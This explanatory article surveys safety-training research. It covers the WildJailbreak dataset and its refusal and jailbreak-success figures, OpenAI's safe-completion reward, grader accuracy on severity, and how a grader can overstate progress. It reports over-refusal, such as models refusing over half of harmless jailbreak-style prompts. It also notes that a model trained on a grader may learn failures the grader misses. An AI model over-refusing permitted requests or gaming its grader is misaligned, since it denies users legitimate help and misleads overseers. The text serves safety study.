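They used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with model-written answers, in four groups:

| Group | Examples | Content |
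|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | Direct harmful requests in 13 risk categories, with refusals |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to make raw sushi safe |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | The harmful requests rewritten with two to seven tactics |
| Adversarial harmless | 78,706 | Harmless requests rewritten to look like jailbreaks |

These proportions are not based on real use. For the main experiment, Jiang, Rao and colleagues added 50,000 examples from each group to 300,000 examples of ordinary instructions and trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on the combined set. They then repeated the training without some of the groups. The results below come from the full version of the paper, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024).

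| Safety data used | Plain attacks that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Plain harmless requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful groups | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Both plain groups | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Both adversarial groups | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
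| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

No experiment removed just one group from the full set, but comparing pairs of rows in the table comes close to that test. Removing both adversarial groups left the model almost as vulnerable to jailbreaks as it had been without safety data. With both plain groups removed, the model let through a fifth of the plain attacks, which suggests that learning to refuse disguised requests doesn't automatically teach a model to refuse plain ones.

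The adversarial harmless examples prevented the largest failure. Without them, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, apparently because it had learned to refuse the style. The plain harmless examples made much less difference. Adding them to the plain harmful ones lowered the refusal rate on plain harmless requests from 10.4% to 6.4%.

A frequency-weighted test could easily miss the 54%, because few users write elaborate role-play around an innocent question.

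Small differences in the table mean little. The rates for plain attacks all match whole numbers out of 159 prompts, so the gap between 3.1% and 1.9% is two prompts. The jailbreak test is also favorable to the trained models, because its prompts came from the same pipeline as the training data. On jailbreaks from a separate collection, Do Anything Now, the attack success rate with all four groups was 14.0%, about eight times the 1.7% in the table but still far below the 66.0% without safety data.

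### Rewarding the less harmful answer

WildJailbreak teaches a model to refuse or to comply. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, teaches the model to give as much help as its policies allow. As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains, one scoring model rates each answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

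An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. For example, a firework technician or a bomb-maker might ask the same question. Using invented scores, full instructions might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for 0.1, and a general explanation that refers the user to professional standards might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for 0.6. The model learns to give the general explanation. When it makes a mistake, it will more often reveal one detail too many than give a complete recipe.

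To see whether this happened, OpenAI's researchers had a reasoning model grade every unsafe answer on the four-level scale mentioned in the first section:

| Level | Worst-case severity and likelihood |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Low severity, or an extremely low likelihood |
| Low | Moderate severity, low likelihood |
| Moderate | Moderate severity, non-trivial likelihood |
| High | High severity, or a high likelihood of moderate or severe harm |

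OpenAI tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each prompt. The models in one pair differed only in their safety training method. The other pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking.

The matched pair shows that one model can fail about as often as another but do less harm. On malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe overall, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on requests about illegal activity. The safe-completion model's failures were less severe overall. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the matched models again failed about equally often, while GPT-5 failed less often than o3. Of o3's failures, 42.7% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

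Shares like these are hard to interpret without the failure rate. If a developer eliminated every mild failure and left the grave ones alone, the share of failures that are grave would rise to 100%, even though the model had become safer. The paper's appendix also reports severity as a share of all answers, which avoids this problem, and shows the same shift towards milder failures.

Human reviewers, who saw none of OpenAI's policies, broadly agreed with the grader. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and gave the lowest safety rating to half as many answers from GPT-5 as from o3. For the matched pair, the number of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third.

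The formula handles the gravest requests poorly because the reward can't go below zero. A usable weapons recipe scores the same as a definite but minor violation, and barely lower than an unhelpful refusal. Suppose a general answer would certainly earn 0.6, and a detailed one would earn 1 if the grader judged it safe and 0 if not. A model that maximises the reward would give the detailed answer whenever the chance of a violation was below 40%. If a violation scored −100 instead, the model would do so only when the chance was below about 0.4%. As a further safeguard, OpenAI runs classifiers and a separate reasoning model over conversations about biology.

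Other developers subtract a penalty whose size depends on the error. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), the penalty is 3 points for a clinically dangerous suggestion, 2 for an invented fact and 1.5 for a missed critical question. When an answer contains several related errors, only the most serious one counts, so that one mistake isn't penalized several times. The largest penalty is twice the smallest, which may suit a medical interview but is a far narrower range than the 20-to-1 scale in *SciHazard*, which is itself too narrow for weapons.

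### Can a grader tell how severe an answer is?

Training of this kind depends on the grader. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people rate the severity of both the prompt and the answer on a four-level scale for 1,250 exchanges with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the exchanges, equally severe in 36%, and more severe in 3%. Counting harmful answers without regard to severity gives 141, or 11.3%. Of these, 95 were low severity, 39 medium and 7 high.

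Of the 40 answers that were worse than their prompts, 32 followed a prompt with no harmful content. A developer who collects training examples by filtering prompts for harmful content would miss these 32. Most of them were mild, and none reached the highest severity level. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, so the percentages don't estimate rates in real traffic.

Hu and colleagues then had language models do the rating. With the basic instructions, GPT-5 was correct on 82% of the prompts it labelled harmful but on only 23% of the answers it labelled harmful. It also missed more than half of the answers that people had labelled harmful. Nearly half of all grading errors involved educational or explanatory text. Safe-completion training produces that sort of text, so a grader with this flaw would penalize many of the answers the method is meant to encourage. OpenAI's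 own graders work from detailed policies and may be better.

Training a scoring model to rank answers by severity seems to help. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that such a model picked the safer of two answers more accurately than the alternatives. Most of the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, and the researchers don't claim that the result holds for pairs built differently.

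### When the same logs set the lesson and the exam

When a developer trains on failures found in traffic and then measures progress on traffic, some of the improvement will be real. If users often ask for something the model handles badly, training on those requests should improve the next month's answers. But the score can overstate the progress, because it includes only the failures that the developer's grader detects.

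Suppose a service produces 10,000 unsafe answers per million. The grader flags 8,000 of them but doesn't detect the kind of failure in the other 2,000. Each round of training halves the number of flagged failures and doesn't affect the others.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged failures | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed failures | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
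| Reported reduction | | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| True reduction | | 40% | 60% | 70% |

After three rounds, the grader misses two thirds of the remaining failures. The real share could be larger, because a model trained on a grader's verdicts may learn to produce failures that the grader misses. Active learning can also miss failures. If the current classifier gives some kind of harm a score near zero, only the randomly selected examples can include it, which is a good reason to keep selecting some examples at random even though few of them are harmful.

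Refusals also drive some users away, so a kind of failure can become rarer in traffic although the model handles it no better.

A developer can reduce the problem by training on conversations up to one date and testing on later ones, which at least prevents the model from being scored on prompts it has memorised. The developer can also use different graders for training and testing, much as OpenAI used a separate attacker model for half of its GPT-6 Astra jailbreak prompts. Challenging sets need particular care because they consist of past failures, which are also the most natural training data.

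The most direct check is for people to read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. In the example, about one in 500 of these would be a missed failure, so reading 5,000 would turn up around ten, enough to show that the grader misses some failures and probably which kind. This wouldn't work for weapons, where failures are too rare for a sample of that size to catch.
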